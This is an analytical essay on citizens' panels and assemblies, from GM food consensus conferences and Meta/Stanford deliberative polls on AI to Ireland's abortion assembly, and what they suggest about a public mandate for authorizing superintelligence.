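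The lay panel opposed any extension of patent rights, asked for compulsory labels on GM food, and thought British regulation was strict but could be better. The organizers announced that the panel had given plant biotechnology its "qualified support". A campaign group published extracts from the same report under the title "Whose consensus?", to show how far the panel disagreed with government policy. The organizers had told the members to write a single report without minority views, which made it easier for both sides to claim the panel's support. Among themselves, members had also worried about who controlled the technology, but their report dealt mostly with safety rules and patents.

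Parliament had no decision to make on GM crops at the time, but environment ministry officials used the report to defend their regulations against pressure from industry and other ministries.

In 2003 the British government organized a much larger debate called "GM Nation?". Anyone could attend its 675 open meetings. Ten smaller groups, each meeting on two days a fortnight apart, served as a check on the views of the self-selected crowds. According to *Deliberative Impacts* (Goodin and Dryzek 2006), supporters of GM food within the government wanted an endorsement and didn't get one. The official report found little support for growing GM crops commercially any time soon, and found that people's attitudes hardened the more they engaged with the subject. The government promised labels and rules to keep GM and other crops apart, but otherwise continued to assess each crop separately.

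### France: a panel that confirmed existing policy

In February 1997 France allowed companies to sell Bt176, a GM maize, but did not allow farmers to grow it. Nearly everyone criticized this combination. A new government legalized its cultivation that November. In the same announcement it promised a public debate based on the Danish model, and said it would approve no GM plants other than maize until the debate was over. Environmental groups complained that the government was consulting the public after making the decision. But the promise also meant that applicants for other GM plants had to wait for a lay panel to finish, though they didn't need its consent. Making applicants wait is a small part of what a power to authorize would involve.

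The government gave the job of organizing the conference to OPECST, the French parliament's technology assessment office. Jean-Yves Le Déaut, the member of parliament in charge, was already interviewing experts for his own report, and the panel had to choose its witnesses from the people he had consulted. The steering committee consisted of seven academics, with no campaigners or company representatives. They had a marketing agency recruit the 15 panel members because they feared that newspaper advertisements would attract people planted by pressure groups. The organizers described their approach as "snatching the debate away from its usual protagonists". Several environmental groups refused to take part.

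The members were less docile than either the organizers or the environmental groups expected. They interrupted their teachers and made experts return to points they had skipped. After questioning 27 experts in June 1998, they spent 20 hours writing a report that many observers summarized as "yes, but". They accepted GM crops on several conditions:

- reliable labels, and a system for tracing GM products through the food chain
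- representatives of the public in the regulatory system
- laws making somebody liable for harm discovered later
- more public research on ecological risks
- no use of genes for antibiotic resistance, which plant breeders used as markers

Part of the panel wanted a moratorium until the conditions were met. Marris and Joly call this unusual for a consensus conference and suggest it happened because several witnesses had urged the panel to ask for a moratorium.

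On July 30 the government said it would approve two more kinds of GM maize. It also declared a two-year moratorium on plants such as oilseed rape that might cross with other species, and decided to consider antibiotic-resistance genes case by case, despite the panel's request. Most of this matched what it had announced the previous November. The government never replied directly to the panel's report. Marris and Joly conclude that the panel added legitimacy to a policy that some people in the government had not accepted. In June 1999 France called for a suspension of new GM approvals across the European Union and in effect got one.

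The government agreed to the new maize less than six weeks after the panel reported. When Marris and Joly wrote, more than a year later, work on the tracing system the panel had asked for still consisted mostly of feasibility studies. If a panel gave conditional permission for superintelligence, developers and governments might also act on the permission before meeting the conditions, which is another reason to treat such permission as provisional.

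### Australia, and countries with thinner records

Advocacy groups convened Australia's first consensus conference in March 1999. Its 14 members included a stockbroker, an engineer and a tarot reader, according to Hendriks. They recommended caution on GM food, but not a ban or a moratorium.

Australia had seen little public debate on the subject before the conference. The conference got substantial press coverage, and speakers cited it in later legislative debates. Goodin and Dryzek also describe the conference's effect on Monsanto, then the main company behind GM crops. Monsanto's representative treated the event as a chance to reassure people who needed some instruction, and the panel reacted with hostility. By the time the panel delivered its report, the representative had moved from a reserved seat on the floor to one in the balcony. Monsanto realized that it could lose the public argument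 and changed how it communicated.

A Canadian research institution held a conference on food biotechnology in the same month. *Publics at the technology table* (Einsiedel, Jelsøe and Breck, 2001) compares it with the Australian and Danish conferences. South Korea held conferences on GM food in 1998 and cloning in 1999, Japan on gene therapy in 1998, and Switzerland on genetic engineering and food in 1999. Hendriks found little sign that conferences outside Denmark directly affected policy, partly because many panels reported after the government had already decided. Officials and experts often came to see lay people differently, but they rarely changed their minds about the technology.

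Taiwan's 2008 conference on GM food increased its members' knowledge and affected their attitudes. *Evaluating the 2008 consensus conference on genetically modified foods in Taiwan* nevertheless finds that the government's habit of leaving decisions to experts influenced the outcome.

### Human enhancement in the United States

Organizers had a chance to consult people earlier about nanotechnology, which is engineering at the scale of molecules. A 2003 American law named consensus conferences as one way to ensure that nanotechnology research took account of social concerns. Panels met in Britain and in Madison, Wisconsin, in 2005, and in Germany in 2006. In March 2008, the National Citizens' Technology Forum considered the use of nanotechnology, biotechnology, computing and brain science to enhance human abilities. Most of these enhancements did not exist yet, and in that respect the forum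 resembles a panel on superintelligence more than the GM food conferences do.

Hamlett, Cobb and Guston and their colleagues ran the National Citizens' Technology Forum with 74 people at six universities, from New Hampshire to California (*National Citizens' Technology Forum*, 2008). An organizers' brochure quoted in Foresight Institute's *US citizens weigh in on nanotechnology for human enhancement* gives the number as 86, perhaps because some people later dropped out. The universities advertised in newspapers and online and then chose a varied group from the applicants, so this was not strictly sortition. Liberals made up 41% of the panelists and conservatives 14%, compared with 25% and 36% of the country.

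Panelists read a 61-page briefing and met at their own site for a weekend. They then joined panelists from the other sites for nine two-hour online sessions, some of which included experts. The panelists at each site met for a second weekend to write their own report. Each panelist received $500.

All six panels doubted that regulation was adequate and wanted the public to have more information. Five wanted treating disease to take priority over enhancement, and five wanted public and private investment so that people would get the most benefit from the technologies. The organizers surveyed the panelists before and after the panels met.

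| Panelists' view | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| At least somewhat certain that the benefits of enhancement would exceed the risks | 82% | 66% |
| Hopeful about the technologies | 98% | 98% |
| Worried about the technologies | 65% | 80% |
| No opinion on whether benefits or risks were greater | 55% | 3% |
| Risks greater than benefits | 6% | 28% |
| Risks and benefits equal | 16% | 23% |
| Benefits greater than risks | 23% | 46% |
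| Average support for government research spending, from 1 to 11 | 7.3 | 6.3 |

NC State University's *Study Shows Increased Education on Nanotech, Human Enhancement Increases Public Concerns* has an accurate headline, but the share of panelists who thought the benefits were greater also doubled, as the number with no opinion fell sharply. Among those who had an opinion, the share who thought the benefits were greater fell slightly, from 51% to 47%, while the share who thought the risks were greater rose from 13% to 29%. The panelists became more cautious, but optimists still outnumbered pessimists. The results in the first row of the table are much more favorable than those in the last rows, on risks and benefits, perhaps because one question made it easier to have no opinion.

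The briefing may have contributed to the caution. It included short fictional scenes that scientists had checked for technical plausibility. In one, a brain chip loads information into people's heads overnight, but they can't sleep without a magnetic cage around the head. In another, the authorities track people through DNA in the sewers. Friendlier scenes featured replacement organs and a device that detects disease early. After deliberating, panelists opposed every hypothetical enhancement they were asked about except implants to catch diseases before they become dangerous. They had previously been neutral about implants for communicating with computers. These opinions match the tone of the scenes fairly well, but people might prefer medical uses anyway, and the surveys can't separate the effect of the scenes from that of the discussions.

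The panelists showed little sign of the false agreement that critics suspect in the Danish reports. In the final survey, 81% personally endorsed almost every major point in their own panel's report, and only 3% objected to many of them. But they were less confident at the end than at the start that they could affect political outcomes. Their doubt was reasonable, since *The U.S. National Citizens’ Technology Forum on Human Enhancement* finds no formal or direct link between the forum and policymakers' decisions.

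### The same procedure in three political systems

Dryzek and Tucker compared consensus conferences on GM food in Denmark, France and the United States by who set them up, whether people thought they were legitimate, and how they affected policy and public debate. They attributed the differences to how each state treats groups outside government.

Denmark is "actively inclusive", meaning the state brings outside groups into policymaking, and it used lay panels to integrate their views with others. France is "exclusive", meaning officials keep outside groups at a distance, and they used the panel to manage a political problem. The United States is "passively inclusive", meaning groups are free to organize and lobby but the state does little to bring them in. Panels there become a form of advocacy.

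The details of the French conference fit this account. So does the American forum on enhancement, though its subject was different. Universities ran the forum as research, and Hamlett and colleagues ended their report by urging decision-makers to pay attention to it, much as a campaign group would. But Dryzek and Tucker compared only three countries and gave each a different label, so other explanations are possible. For example, Denmark had a permanent board with ties to parliament. The French organized their conference in six months instead of the usual twelve and held it during a World Cup that France hosted and won, which probably drew attention away from it.

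Dryzek concluded in a 2006 talk, summarized in PATH Conference's *Proceedings of Conference* (2006), that mini-publics need supporting structures in government and public life, and that the right structures depend on the kind of state. If an American university or foundation convened a panel on superintelligence, each side would probably cite the result only when it suited them. A law requiring the panel's permission would prevent this, but Congress would have to pass it, and the United States has little experience of giving lay panels a formal role.

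### What became of the advice

Goodin and Dryzek list eight ways a mini-public can have an effect. It can make policy itself, give officials advice that they take up, or inform public debate. It can test the market for a policy by showing whether people would accept it even after a briefing, and it can make a policy more legitimate. It can also help the public oversee officials, resist attempts to co-opt opponents, or give participants the confidence to organize.

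The table applies this list to the best-documented cases. Goodin and Dryzek themselves classify the Australian case as informing debate and "GM Nation?" as a market test.

| Panel | Verdict | Main effect |
|---|---|---|
| Britain, 1994 | Qualified support, with labels and no wider patent rights | Made existing regulation more legitimate |
| France, 1998 | Yes with conditions; some members wanted a moratorium | Made existing policy more legitimate |
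| Australia, 1999 | Caution, but no ban | Informed debate; tested the market for Monsanto |
| Britain, 2003 | Caution and little support for early commercial growing | Tested the market for the government |
| United States, 2008 | Continued research with better oversight, and treatment before enhancement | None documented |

None of these panels made policy, and it is hard to show that officials adopted any major recommendation because a panel had made it. Goodin and Dryzek chose their examples to illustrate success, so their list shows what effects panels can have but not how often they have them. They also didn't try to explain why some panels have an effect while others have none.

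If a panel had the power to authorize superintelligence, companies could use market testing to sway it. Monsanto learned from an advisory panel that lecturing people doesn't work. An AI company could pay for dozens of private panels, find out which witnesses and arguments won the most votes, and use them when the official assembly met. Requiring companies and their critics to publish any such trials would help.

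Using a mini-public to legitimize a decision can also backfire. Goodin and Dryzek point out that activists may treat a mini-public as the political system's last chance. If the panel agrees with them and the government ignores it, the activists have a stronger argument for breaking the law. A government that went ahead with superintelligence after a panel rejected it might be worse off than one that had never consulted a panel.

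### Why the panels were more cautious than governments

*Promethean Elites Encounter Precautionary Publics* (Dryzek, Goodin and colleagues, 2009) examined panels on GM food in France, the United States, Canada, Britain, Australia and Switzerland. The panels almost always took a more precautionary view than governing elites did. Dryzek and colleagues call the more common outlook among elites "Promethean", meaning confident in technological progress and in people's ability to manage its risks.

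They see structural reasons for the difference, and the French case suggests some of them. Ministers there had to consider trade disputes with the United States and pressure from the European Commission. The panel's 15 members did not, so they could concentrate on whether they wanted GM food and on what terms.

The choice of cases probably explains part of the gap. The panels in all six countries considered the same subject, and governments tended to convene them once a controversy had started. Technologies that the public already likes rarely get a consensus conference. GM food also offered shoppers few obvious benefits. In 1997 the French prime minister's office said the public was ready to accept genetic modification for making medicines but reluctant to accept it in food. A Danish panel drew a similar distinction in 1992, objecting to animals designed to suit existing farming methods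 but supporting genetic engineering to help treat incurable diseases. Novo Nordisk, a Danish biotechnology company, reconsidered its research plans as a result.

Biased briefings are a less convincing explanation for the panels' caution, at least in Britain in 1994 and in France. The British sponsor wanted support for biotechnology, and environmental groups thought most of the French organizers and teachers favored it. Any bias among the organizers should have made those panels less cautious. The explanation is harder to rule out in Australia, where advocacy groups convened the panel.

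Comparing panels with elites also doesn't show that deliberation made anybody more cautious. The members may have been as wary as the general public when they arrived, and an opinion poll would then have found a similar gap. "GM Nation?" and the American forum suggest that learning about a technology makes people warier, but many people at the open British meetings already held strong views, and the American panelists leaned left.

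Dryzek and colleagues ask why elites sponsor panels that keep disagreeing with them. If policy hardly changes afterwards, the panels can't do much to make it legitimate. They think panels can more plausibly legitimate policy where elites are less Promethean. In Denmark, for example, many politicians believe that environmental protection and economic growth can go together.

### How a panel on superintelligence might lean

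Judging by this record, a panel on superintelligence would probably be warier than the government that convened it, but wouldn't refuse outright. Marris and Joly find that consensus conferences typically set conditions for a technology to go ahead rather than ruling for or against it. Panels on GM food that were described as "precautionary" mostly approved it with conditions.

Many of those conditions wouldn't work for superintelligence. Labels were a central demand in Britain and France because they let people who distrusted GM food avoid buying it, so a panel could approve the technology without forcing it on them. Nobody could avoid superintelligence that way, so panel members would have to rely on conditions about safety. If experts told them that nobody could yet meet those conditions, their usual conditional approval would amount to a refusal for the time being.

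The panels' preference for medical uses would favor developers, who could present superintelligence as a way to cure diseases. Members should then ask whether narrower AI systems could deliver the same cures, and the organizers would have to let them. In 1991 and 1992, a German research center brought together about 50 representatives of industry, regulators, campaign groups and others to assess crops that tolerate weedkillers. They took part as partisans and specialists, so it wasn't a mini-public. Environmental groups asked to compare the crops with other ways of controlling weeds, and the organizers refused. The critics also had to prove that the crops were risky, since otherwise the government would have no grounds for a ban. They eventually walked out, and one complained that the organizers had managed to "destroy participation by throwing paper on top of people". If a panel had to authorize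 superintelligence, the burden of proof would fall on developers instead.

Elites are also more divided over AI than they were over GM crops. Amodei and many employees of AI companies have asked for slower AI development, whereas Monsanto's chief executive didn't campaign for slower progress on GM maize. A panel that heard from Amodei and these employees might find its own caution fairly close to theirs.

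Panels can also be cautious much more easily when they only give advice. These panels could ask for more research, stricter rules and better labels without having to pay for them or explain the delay to people waiting for the technology. If a panel could stop superintelligence, some members might become less cautious as companies and patients' groups told them what they would lose from a delay, while others might become more careful because their approval would also take effect.

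## What deliberative polls and assemblies on AI have found

The largest deliberations on AI have been deliberative polls, in which hundreds of people rate proposals written by others. This gives them less control than members of a consensus conference have. The panels on GM food, for example, wrote their own reports, and some wrote their own questions.

Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab, which Fishkin directs, has run most of the polls on AI. Its main partner is Meta. According to Democracy Technologies, Meta was the first private company to initiate a deliberative poll.

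### How a deliberative poll works

Chang, Ciesla and colleagues (2024), in *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis*, describe a forum on AI chatbots that Meta and Stanford held in October 2023. Its 1,545 participants came from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States, and each country deliberated separately. The forum went as follows:

1. The polling company YouGov surveyed about 16,300 people and asked whether they would like to take part in online discussions.
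2. Of the 5,476 who were interested, the organizers invited 3,974 and put the other 1,502 in a control group, whose members would only answer surveys.
3. Participants received a briefing with background and arguments for and against 38 proposals. An advisory committee had checked it.
4. They discussed the proposals by video in small groups. Software managed the queue of speakers, prompted quiet members, intervened when people were uncivil and moved the group through the agenda.
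5. Each group agreed on questions for a panel of experts with competing views, who answered them in a session for everyone. Small groups and expert sessions alternated over a weekend.
6. Participants and the control group took a second survey.

The sample was less random than the method's description suggests. YouGov draws on people who have signed up to take surveys, and only about 9% of those it first interviewed took part in the forum. Chang and colleagues weighted the results by traits such as age, gender and education, and say the results apply to each country's whole population. They show that participants and the control group mostly held similar views beforehand. But everyone in both groups had expressed interest in the forum, so comparing them can't establish whether they resembled people who weren't interested.

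### What a change of opinion shows

People's opinions can change between two surveys for reasons unrelated to the discussion. The control group helps to separate these from the effect of the forum:

effect of the forum = change among participants − change among the control group

For example, one proposal would let chatbots use a person's past conversations without telling them. On a scale from 0 to 10, American participants' average support fell by 0.97 points, to 4.15. Support in the control group, which had no discussion, fell by 0.37 points. The forum therefore lowered support by about 0.6 points, and more than a third of the drop among participants had some other cause, such as the news or having thought about the first survey.

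Chang and colleagues made this comparison for 36 proposals in each of four countries, or 144 times. The forum had a statistically significant effect in 30 cases, while chance would produce about seven. Spain had 11 of these cases and the United States only four, compared with about two expected by chance in each country. The American participants mostly ended the weekend with the opinions they arrived with. Chang and colleagues reply that it is also worth knowing which opinions people keep after hearing the counterarguments. That seems right, because if a good briefing on superintelligence hardly changed anyone's mind, ordinary polls would be a better guide than they seem.

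The control group is imperfect. About 39% of the people invited to the forum came, while 74% of the control group completed the second survey. People willing to spend a weekend at a forum may differ from those who complete a survey. In Germany, the two groups differed significantly on 13 of the 36 proposals before the forum began, although the differences were fairly small.

Support for a proposal can also rise because undecided people form an opinion. In November 2025, Meta and Stanford held a forum on AI glasses, which can record and interpret what the wearer sees. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2026) reports that the share of participants who wanted people to decide for themselves how to use the glasses in public rose from 59% to 68%. The share with no opinion fell by 9 points, opposition fell by 1 point, and the average rating barely changed.

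Even a large effect doesn't show that participants' new opinions are wiser, or which part of the weekend produced them. A slanted briefing, like a fair one, could move their opinions away from the control group's.

### More positive after deliberating

Stanford has asked participants in three forums whether AI has positive impacts on their lives. In the 2024 forum, 887 people from five countries discussed how AI agents, which carry out tasks for their users, should behave. The 2025 row covers the 319 Americans in the forum on AI glasses.

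| Year | Country | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Brazil | 77.6% | 81.7% |
| 2023 | Spain | 65.8% | 74.6% |
| 2023 | Germany | 56.4% | 61.0% |
| 2023 | United States | 49.8% | 54.4% |
| 2024 | Nigeria | 77.2% | 88.7% |
| 2024 | Turkey | 76.0% | 87.8% |
| 2024 | Saudi Arabia | 75.5% | 83.9% |
| 2024 | India | 71.3% | 83.1% |
| 2024 | South Africa | 62.7% | 63.8% |
| 2025 | United States | 38.2% | 47.2% |

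Participants became more positive in all ten cases, though only slightly in South Africa, so learning about a technology doesn't always make people warier of it. The American panels on human enhancement, however, became more cautious.

One likely reason is that the Stanford question is about usefulness in daily life, and many participants tried the product. The share of American participants who had used ChatGPT or something similar rose from 60% to 71% between the two surveys in 2023. Meta, which had an interest in a favorable result, also helped write the briefings. But the sponsor of Britain's 1994 conference on plant biotechnology wanted support too, and didn't fully get it. The 2023 forum compared participants with a control group on the policy proposals but not on this question, so some of the increase may have had other causes.

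Opinion changed at least as much between the forums as within them. Americans in 2025 were less positive after deliberating than Americans in 2023 had been before deliberating. The two forums had different participants, but the fall in positive views before deliberation, from 49.8% to 38.2%, is larger than chance would readily explain. If an assembly had approved something about AI in 2023 because the public was optimistic, its decision could have been out of date by 2025.

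### Participants wanted control over their own use

Participants most wanted to be informed and in control. In the 2023 forum, a majority in every country supported letting chatbots use past conversations if the user knew about it. Support was higher if users could also see and delete their history, ranging from 78% in the United States to 88% in Spain.

Participants in the forum on AI glasses showed the same preference. Opposition to glasses that would constantly process their surroundings and decide when to record rose from 55% to 73%, partly because participants worried about bystanders who might not want to be filmed. Support for glasses that record only on the wearer's instruction rose from 73% to 86%. Participants gave much the same answers when asked to imagine a time ten years ahead when such glasses were common.

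The glasses forum also gave participants a chatbot that answered questions using only the briefing materials, and 57% used it. Providing one would be a sensible way to deal with assembly members who consult chatbots, because organizers could check its answers against the materials. However, the chatbot would repeat any bias in them.

A forum on AI agents in November 2025 involved the largest group of companies so far and had 503 participants from the United States and India. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* lists Cohere, Meta, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft as partners. Participants favored using agents for low-risk tasks and were wary of using them for medical or financial ones. They became more open to the riskier uses with safeguards, such as requiring the user to approve an action before the agent completed it. They also wanted agents to ask users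 about their cultural norms instead of guessing.

Nearly all of these preferences concern what people can choose for themselves. As with labels on GM food, that kind of choice would do little for someone who didn't want to live alongside superintelligence. The condition about approving an agent's actions is more relevant, but it assumes that people can understand what the system is about to do and can stop it. One of an assembly's main tasks would be to judge whether people could do either with superintelligence.

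In October 2025 Stanford also held a poll on a question closer to public policy. It asked 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado about Colorado's AI law, which covers algorithms that help make decisions about people in areas such as work, health care and housing. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* lists control groups of 273 and 67 people. With 52 people, the margin of error for Colorado is about 14 points even if the sample is perfectly random, so the poll could detect only large differences there.

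### Assemblies and juries without a company sponsor

Public assemblies on AI have been much smaller than the Stanford forums, but most have given their members more time. Tech Policy Press' *Public Participation is Essential to Decide the Future of AI* describes the first national assembly in the United States. The organizers chose 40 adults at random from 21 states, and they met by video over eight days. The members heard from eight computer scientists and AI ethicists about systems built on people's search histories, health records, faces and administrative data. They recognized that these systems involve tradeoffs.

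In November 2025, 40 citizens of French-speaking Switzerland agreed on 20 proposals about AI, which they did not use in their deliberations. According to the report published by EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne, they all thought AI had immense potential to improve society. But they didn't find an "all-AI" world desirable, and they wanted everyone to be free to choose whether to use AI.

Two European panels were more closely tied to official events. Britain's People's Panel on AI, 11 people chosen by lot, followed the public events around the government's AI Safety Summit in November 2023 and then made recommendations. In early 2024, while Belgium held the presidency of the Council of the European Union, 60 randomly selected residents spent three weekends discussing what Europe should do about AI. Both groups advised on how to govern AI, but neither had the power to permit or forbid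 it.

In spring 2026, 99 people from government, the health service, finance, universities, civic groups and the wider public met for a day in Edinburgh. Their main recommendation to the British government was to create a standing citizens' assembly on AI and society, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI*. They also wanted the law to require a public benefit before companies could use Scottish health service data. The event was not itself a mini-public. Its professional participants may give more workable advice on health data than a random sample would, but they have a weaker claim to speak for the public.

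Governments more often ask for written comments, which anyone can send. *Lost in Translation* (Aaronson and Moreno, 2025) examined three such requests about AI. Australia received 510 submissions, the United States 326 and Colombia 73. Academics sent more than half of Colombia's. Aaronson and Moreno conclude that officials in all three countries did little to respond to the comments. A citizens' assembly would at least reach people who don't follow government consultations, but a government that ignores written comments could ignore an assembly's advice just as easily.

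### What the companies changed

Meta publishes examples of how its forums have influenced its products. In 2022 it held a forum on bullying and harassment in virtual worlds, with more than 6,300 people from 32 countries. Meta says the forum played a direct role in its decision to offer creators "mute assist", a tool based on automatic speech detection. According to Meta's *Our 2023 Community Forum on Generative AI*, the chatbot forum influenced notifications to users, the company's approach to chatbot memory, and a more neutral default style for AI agents.

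These claims are plausible, though only Meta knows what it would have done otherwise. On memory, Meta cites an "overwhelming consensus" that chatbots should use past conversations as long as users are aware of it, but doesn't mention that participants in every country preferred the version in which users could delete their history. Meta also gives no example of a profitable feature it dropped because participants rejected it, which would be more persuasive evidence. Its *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* summarizes what participants wanted from agents but doesn't name any product that changed as a result.

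Anthropic went further in one experiment and trained a model on rules from the public. The company trains its Claude models to follow a written set of principles, which it calls a constitution. In 2023 it worked with the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, to gather principles from about 1,000 Americans, who proposed rules online and voted on one another's. Landemore reports in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* that the resulting model was less biased in some areas than the standard one. Anthropic later added a principle from the exercise, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution for its Claude 3 models.

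The experiment didn't become the normal way of writing the rules. Landemore says that a small internal team, with input from the model and a few outside experts, wrote the new constitution that Anthropic published in January 2026. In 2025 an AI interviewer asked nearly 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries how they used AI and what they hoped to use it for, but the participants were customers and didn't deliberate.

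OpenAI's Democratic Inputs to AI program, also in 2023, paid ten teams, chosen from nearly 1,000 applicants, to build ways of gathering public views on AI. Landemore, who advised the program, thinks it fell far short of what a company with OpenAI's reach could have supported. It produced prototypes, and she doesn't credit it with changing any product. Elsewhere, Konya, Schirch and colleagues tested a similar tool in *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI* (2023). Software looks for points of agreement in a large online discussion, and GPT-4, an OpenAI model, turns them into draft policy. Experts and the public then revise the draft before a final vote.

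The Collective Intelligence Project and OpenAI also held what they called an alignment assembly, which began with an online survey of about 1,000 Americans. Audrey Tang, then Taiwan's digital minister, said participants mainly called for good governance and more accountability to users. In the Ministry of Digital Affairs' *Conversation with Lawrence Lessig, Ching-Yi Liu and Isabel Hou*, Tang said the AI companies saw such exercises partly as customer surveys and partly as a way to gain "an air of democratic legitimacy". Taiwan ran its own version in July 2023 and used it to set the agenda for face-to-face meetings in Taipei and Tainan.

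| Exercise | Participants | Known effect on products |
|---|---|---|
| Meta, virtual worlds, 2022 | More than 6,300 | A muting tool for creators |
| Meta, chatbots, 2023 | 1,545 | Notifications, memory policy and a neutral default |
| Anthropic, constitution, 2023 | About 1,000 | An experimental model, and one principle for Claude 3 |
| OpenAI, Democratic Inputs, 2023 | Ten funded teams | None documented |
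| Six companies, AI agents, 2025 | 503 | None documented |

The companies kept the final decision every time, so these exercises are at level 1 of the scale that Ovadya and colleagues propose, where a democratic process only informs a decision. They are fairly good evidence that companies will adopt public suggestions that fit their plans, but almost no evidence of how a company would behave if the public told it to stop.

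### Has anyone asked about superintelligence?

No organizer appears to have asked a mini-public whether anyone should build superintelligence. The questions in the company forums assumed the technology would exist, although participants could reject a feature, such as glasses that record without being prompted. Meta's main question in 2023 was what principles should guide generative AI's engagement with users, and in 2025 it was how people should use AI agents.

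Pollsters have come closer to asking whether the public would authorize superintelligence. *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (Common Dreams, 2026) reports on a September poll about a bill in Congress that would pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) describes a later poll in which over half of US voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI. Respondents to these polls had no briefing or discussion. Some respondents to the later poll may also have had ordinary AI in mind, since Trump had by then told federal agencies to call it "Super Intelligence".

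The effect of deliberation on these majorities is hard to predict. Opposition to the self-directed glasses rose by 18 points during the forum. A shift of that size would lower support for the bill from 68% to 50% or raise it to 86%.

One of the mini-publics that came closest to the question of authorizing superintelligence was a citizens' jury in Brussels. *Deliberating the Algorithmic Future* describes how a representative sample of residents discussed whether and how to develop and use an imaginary AI system that would ration electricity during a shortage. Like superintelligence, the system did not exist yet, and its decisions would affect people who had never agreed to use it. The researchers used speculative fiction and AI-generated pictures to help the jurors imagine it. An assembly on superintelligence would need similar help, but this could steer members' views, as the fictional scenes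 in the American forum on human enhancement may have done. The Brussels question was easier in one respect, because a city could switch off a bad rationing system and go back to the old one.

In an early online discussion of AI risks by the Collective Intelligence Project, participants disagreed most over whether to call AI an extinction risk. According to Tang, about half thought the phrase paralyzed people and amounted to crying wolf, while the other half thought people weren't taking safety seriously enough. The participants were already discussing AI and their disagreement was about language, so it doesn't show what the public would decide. But anyone writing a briefing on superintelligence would have to choose whether to use the phrase, and either choice would probably annoy about half of such a group.

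In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Landemore (2026) proposes a citizens' assembly that would set the pace at which the most advanced AI develops. The assembly would represent humanity's diversity and be independent of AI companies and national governments. To use it for authorization, its organizers would have to give members the option of leaving the technology unbuilt, which the company forums never offered.

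## From an assembly's advice to a political decision: Ireland, Canada and France

Landemore describes the citizens' assemblies of Ireland and France as a tested model for a worldwide deliberation on AI, but wants governments to commit to acting on the results. Governments have responded differently to such assemblies. Ireland legalized same-sex marriage and abortion after assemblies recommended it. British Columbia kept a voting system that its assembly had voted overwhelmingly to replace, and France enacted parts of its climate convention's program, mostly in weaker form.

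### Abortion in Ireland, step by step

Only a referendum can change Ireland's constitution. In 1983 voters added the Eighth Amendment, which gave the unborn a right to life equal to the mother's and kept abortion illegal unless the woman's life was at risk. Politicians couldn't lift that ban without the voters' approval. This is a fairly close parallel to authorizing superintelligence, because the law prohibited something until a particular body approved it. But that body was the electorate, and the citizens' assembly only advised.

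The government that took office in 2016 had promised an assembly without politicians. That July both houses of the Oireachtas, the Irish parliament, passed a resolution that created the assembly and gave it five topics, starting with the Eighth Amendment. The Citizens' Assembly's *About the 2016 – 2018 Citizens' Assembly* puts the total cost at about €1.5 million, not counting staff salaries. Members received expenses but no pay, and the rules excluded anyone who contacted a member to try to influence them.

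The assembly spent five weekends on abortion between November 2016 and April 2017. Mary Laffoy, the judge who chaired it, described the work to a parliamentary committee that September (Oireachtas, 2017). Members heard from 25 experts, whom Laffoy had chosen for their impartiality except in a session on ethics that presented both sides. Seventeen advocacy groups shared one day to speak and answer questions. Six women described how the amendment had affected their own pregnancies. The public sent in more than 13,000 submissions, and staff prepared a random sample for members to discuss.

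Members then voted in four ballots, with the later ones depending on the results of the earlier ones.

| Ballot | Result |
|---|---|
| Keep the clause in full? | 87% said no |
| Delete it, or replace or amend it? | 56% chose to replace or amend it |
| Replace it with what? | 57% chose a clause giving parliament the power to legislate on abortion |
| When should abortion be lawful? | 64% supported abortion without restriction as to reasons; support for specific reasons ranged from 72% to 99% |

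The vote to replace the clause caused some confusion and criticism because campaigners had spent years calling for repeal, according to I-CONnect's *Considering the First Phase of Ireland's Citizen Assembly*. Someone who saw only the second result might have thought that members wanted the constitution to keep protecting the unborn. Laffoy explained that members wanted a new clause to leave no doubt that parliament could legislate.

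Laffoy also told the politicians that the results were only recommendations, and they treated them that way. Parliament had already set up the committee that would consider the report on 4 April 2017, before the assembly voted. In December the committee voted 14–6 to recommend deleting the clause outright, according to The Irish Times' *Eighth Amendment committee agrees to recommend abortion law changes*. It also voted 12–5, with four abstentions, to recommend allowing abortion without restriction up to 12 weeks, partly because it thought a separate rule for rape would be impractical.

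The committee rejected one of the assembly's more popular recommendations, which was to allow abortion up to 22 weeks for serious fetal abnormalities that were unlikely to be fatal. Among assembly members, 80% had supported allowing abortion in these cases. According to the Oireachtas' *Report of the Joint Committee on the Eighth Amendment of the Constitution* (2018), a minister told the Senate he hoped the difference between the committee's position and the assembly's would reassure people that the committee had considered the matter carefully.

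The government then had to choose the wording for the ballot. In January 2018 the prime minister, Leo Varadkar, warned that if voters deleted the clause without replacing it, another right to life in the constitution might make a new abortion law invalid. The government's bill replaced the clause with "Provision may be made by law for the regulation of termination of pregnancy." This was close to what the assembly had recommended and the committee had turned down. Ministers also published an outline of the law they planned to pass, so voters could see that a yes vote would probably lead to abortion on request up to 12 weeks.

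On 25 May 2018, 66.4% of voters approved the change on a turnout of 64%, according to referendum.ie's *Referendum on the Thirty-sixth Amendment of the Constitution Bill 2018*. Parliament passed the new abortion law that December.

| Date | Who decided | Decision | Could they have stopped the change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2016 | Both houses of parliament | To ask an assembly about the Eighth Amendment | They could have declined to ask |
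| April 2017 | Citizens' assembly | To recommend replacing the clause | No |
| December 2017 | Parliamentary committee | To recommend deleting it | No |
| March 2018 | Government and both houses | To hold a referendum on a replacement clause | Yes |
| May 2018 | Voters | To approve the clause | Yes |
| December 2018 | Both houses | To legalize abortion up to 12 weeks | They could have passed a narrower law |

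It's hard to tell how much the assembly contributed. The campaign for repeal was already active, and voters might have approved a similar change without the assembly. But Laffoy said the assembly's results had surprised parts of Irish society, and the final law was quite close to those results. The assembly probably helped persuade politicians that they could propose more than a few exceptions to the ban.

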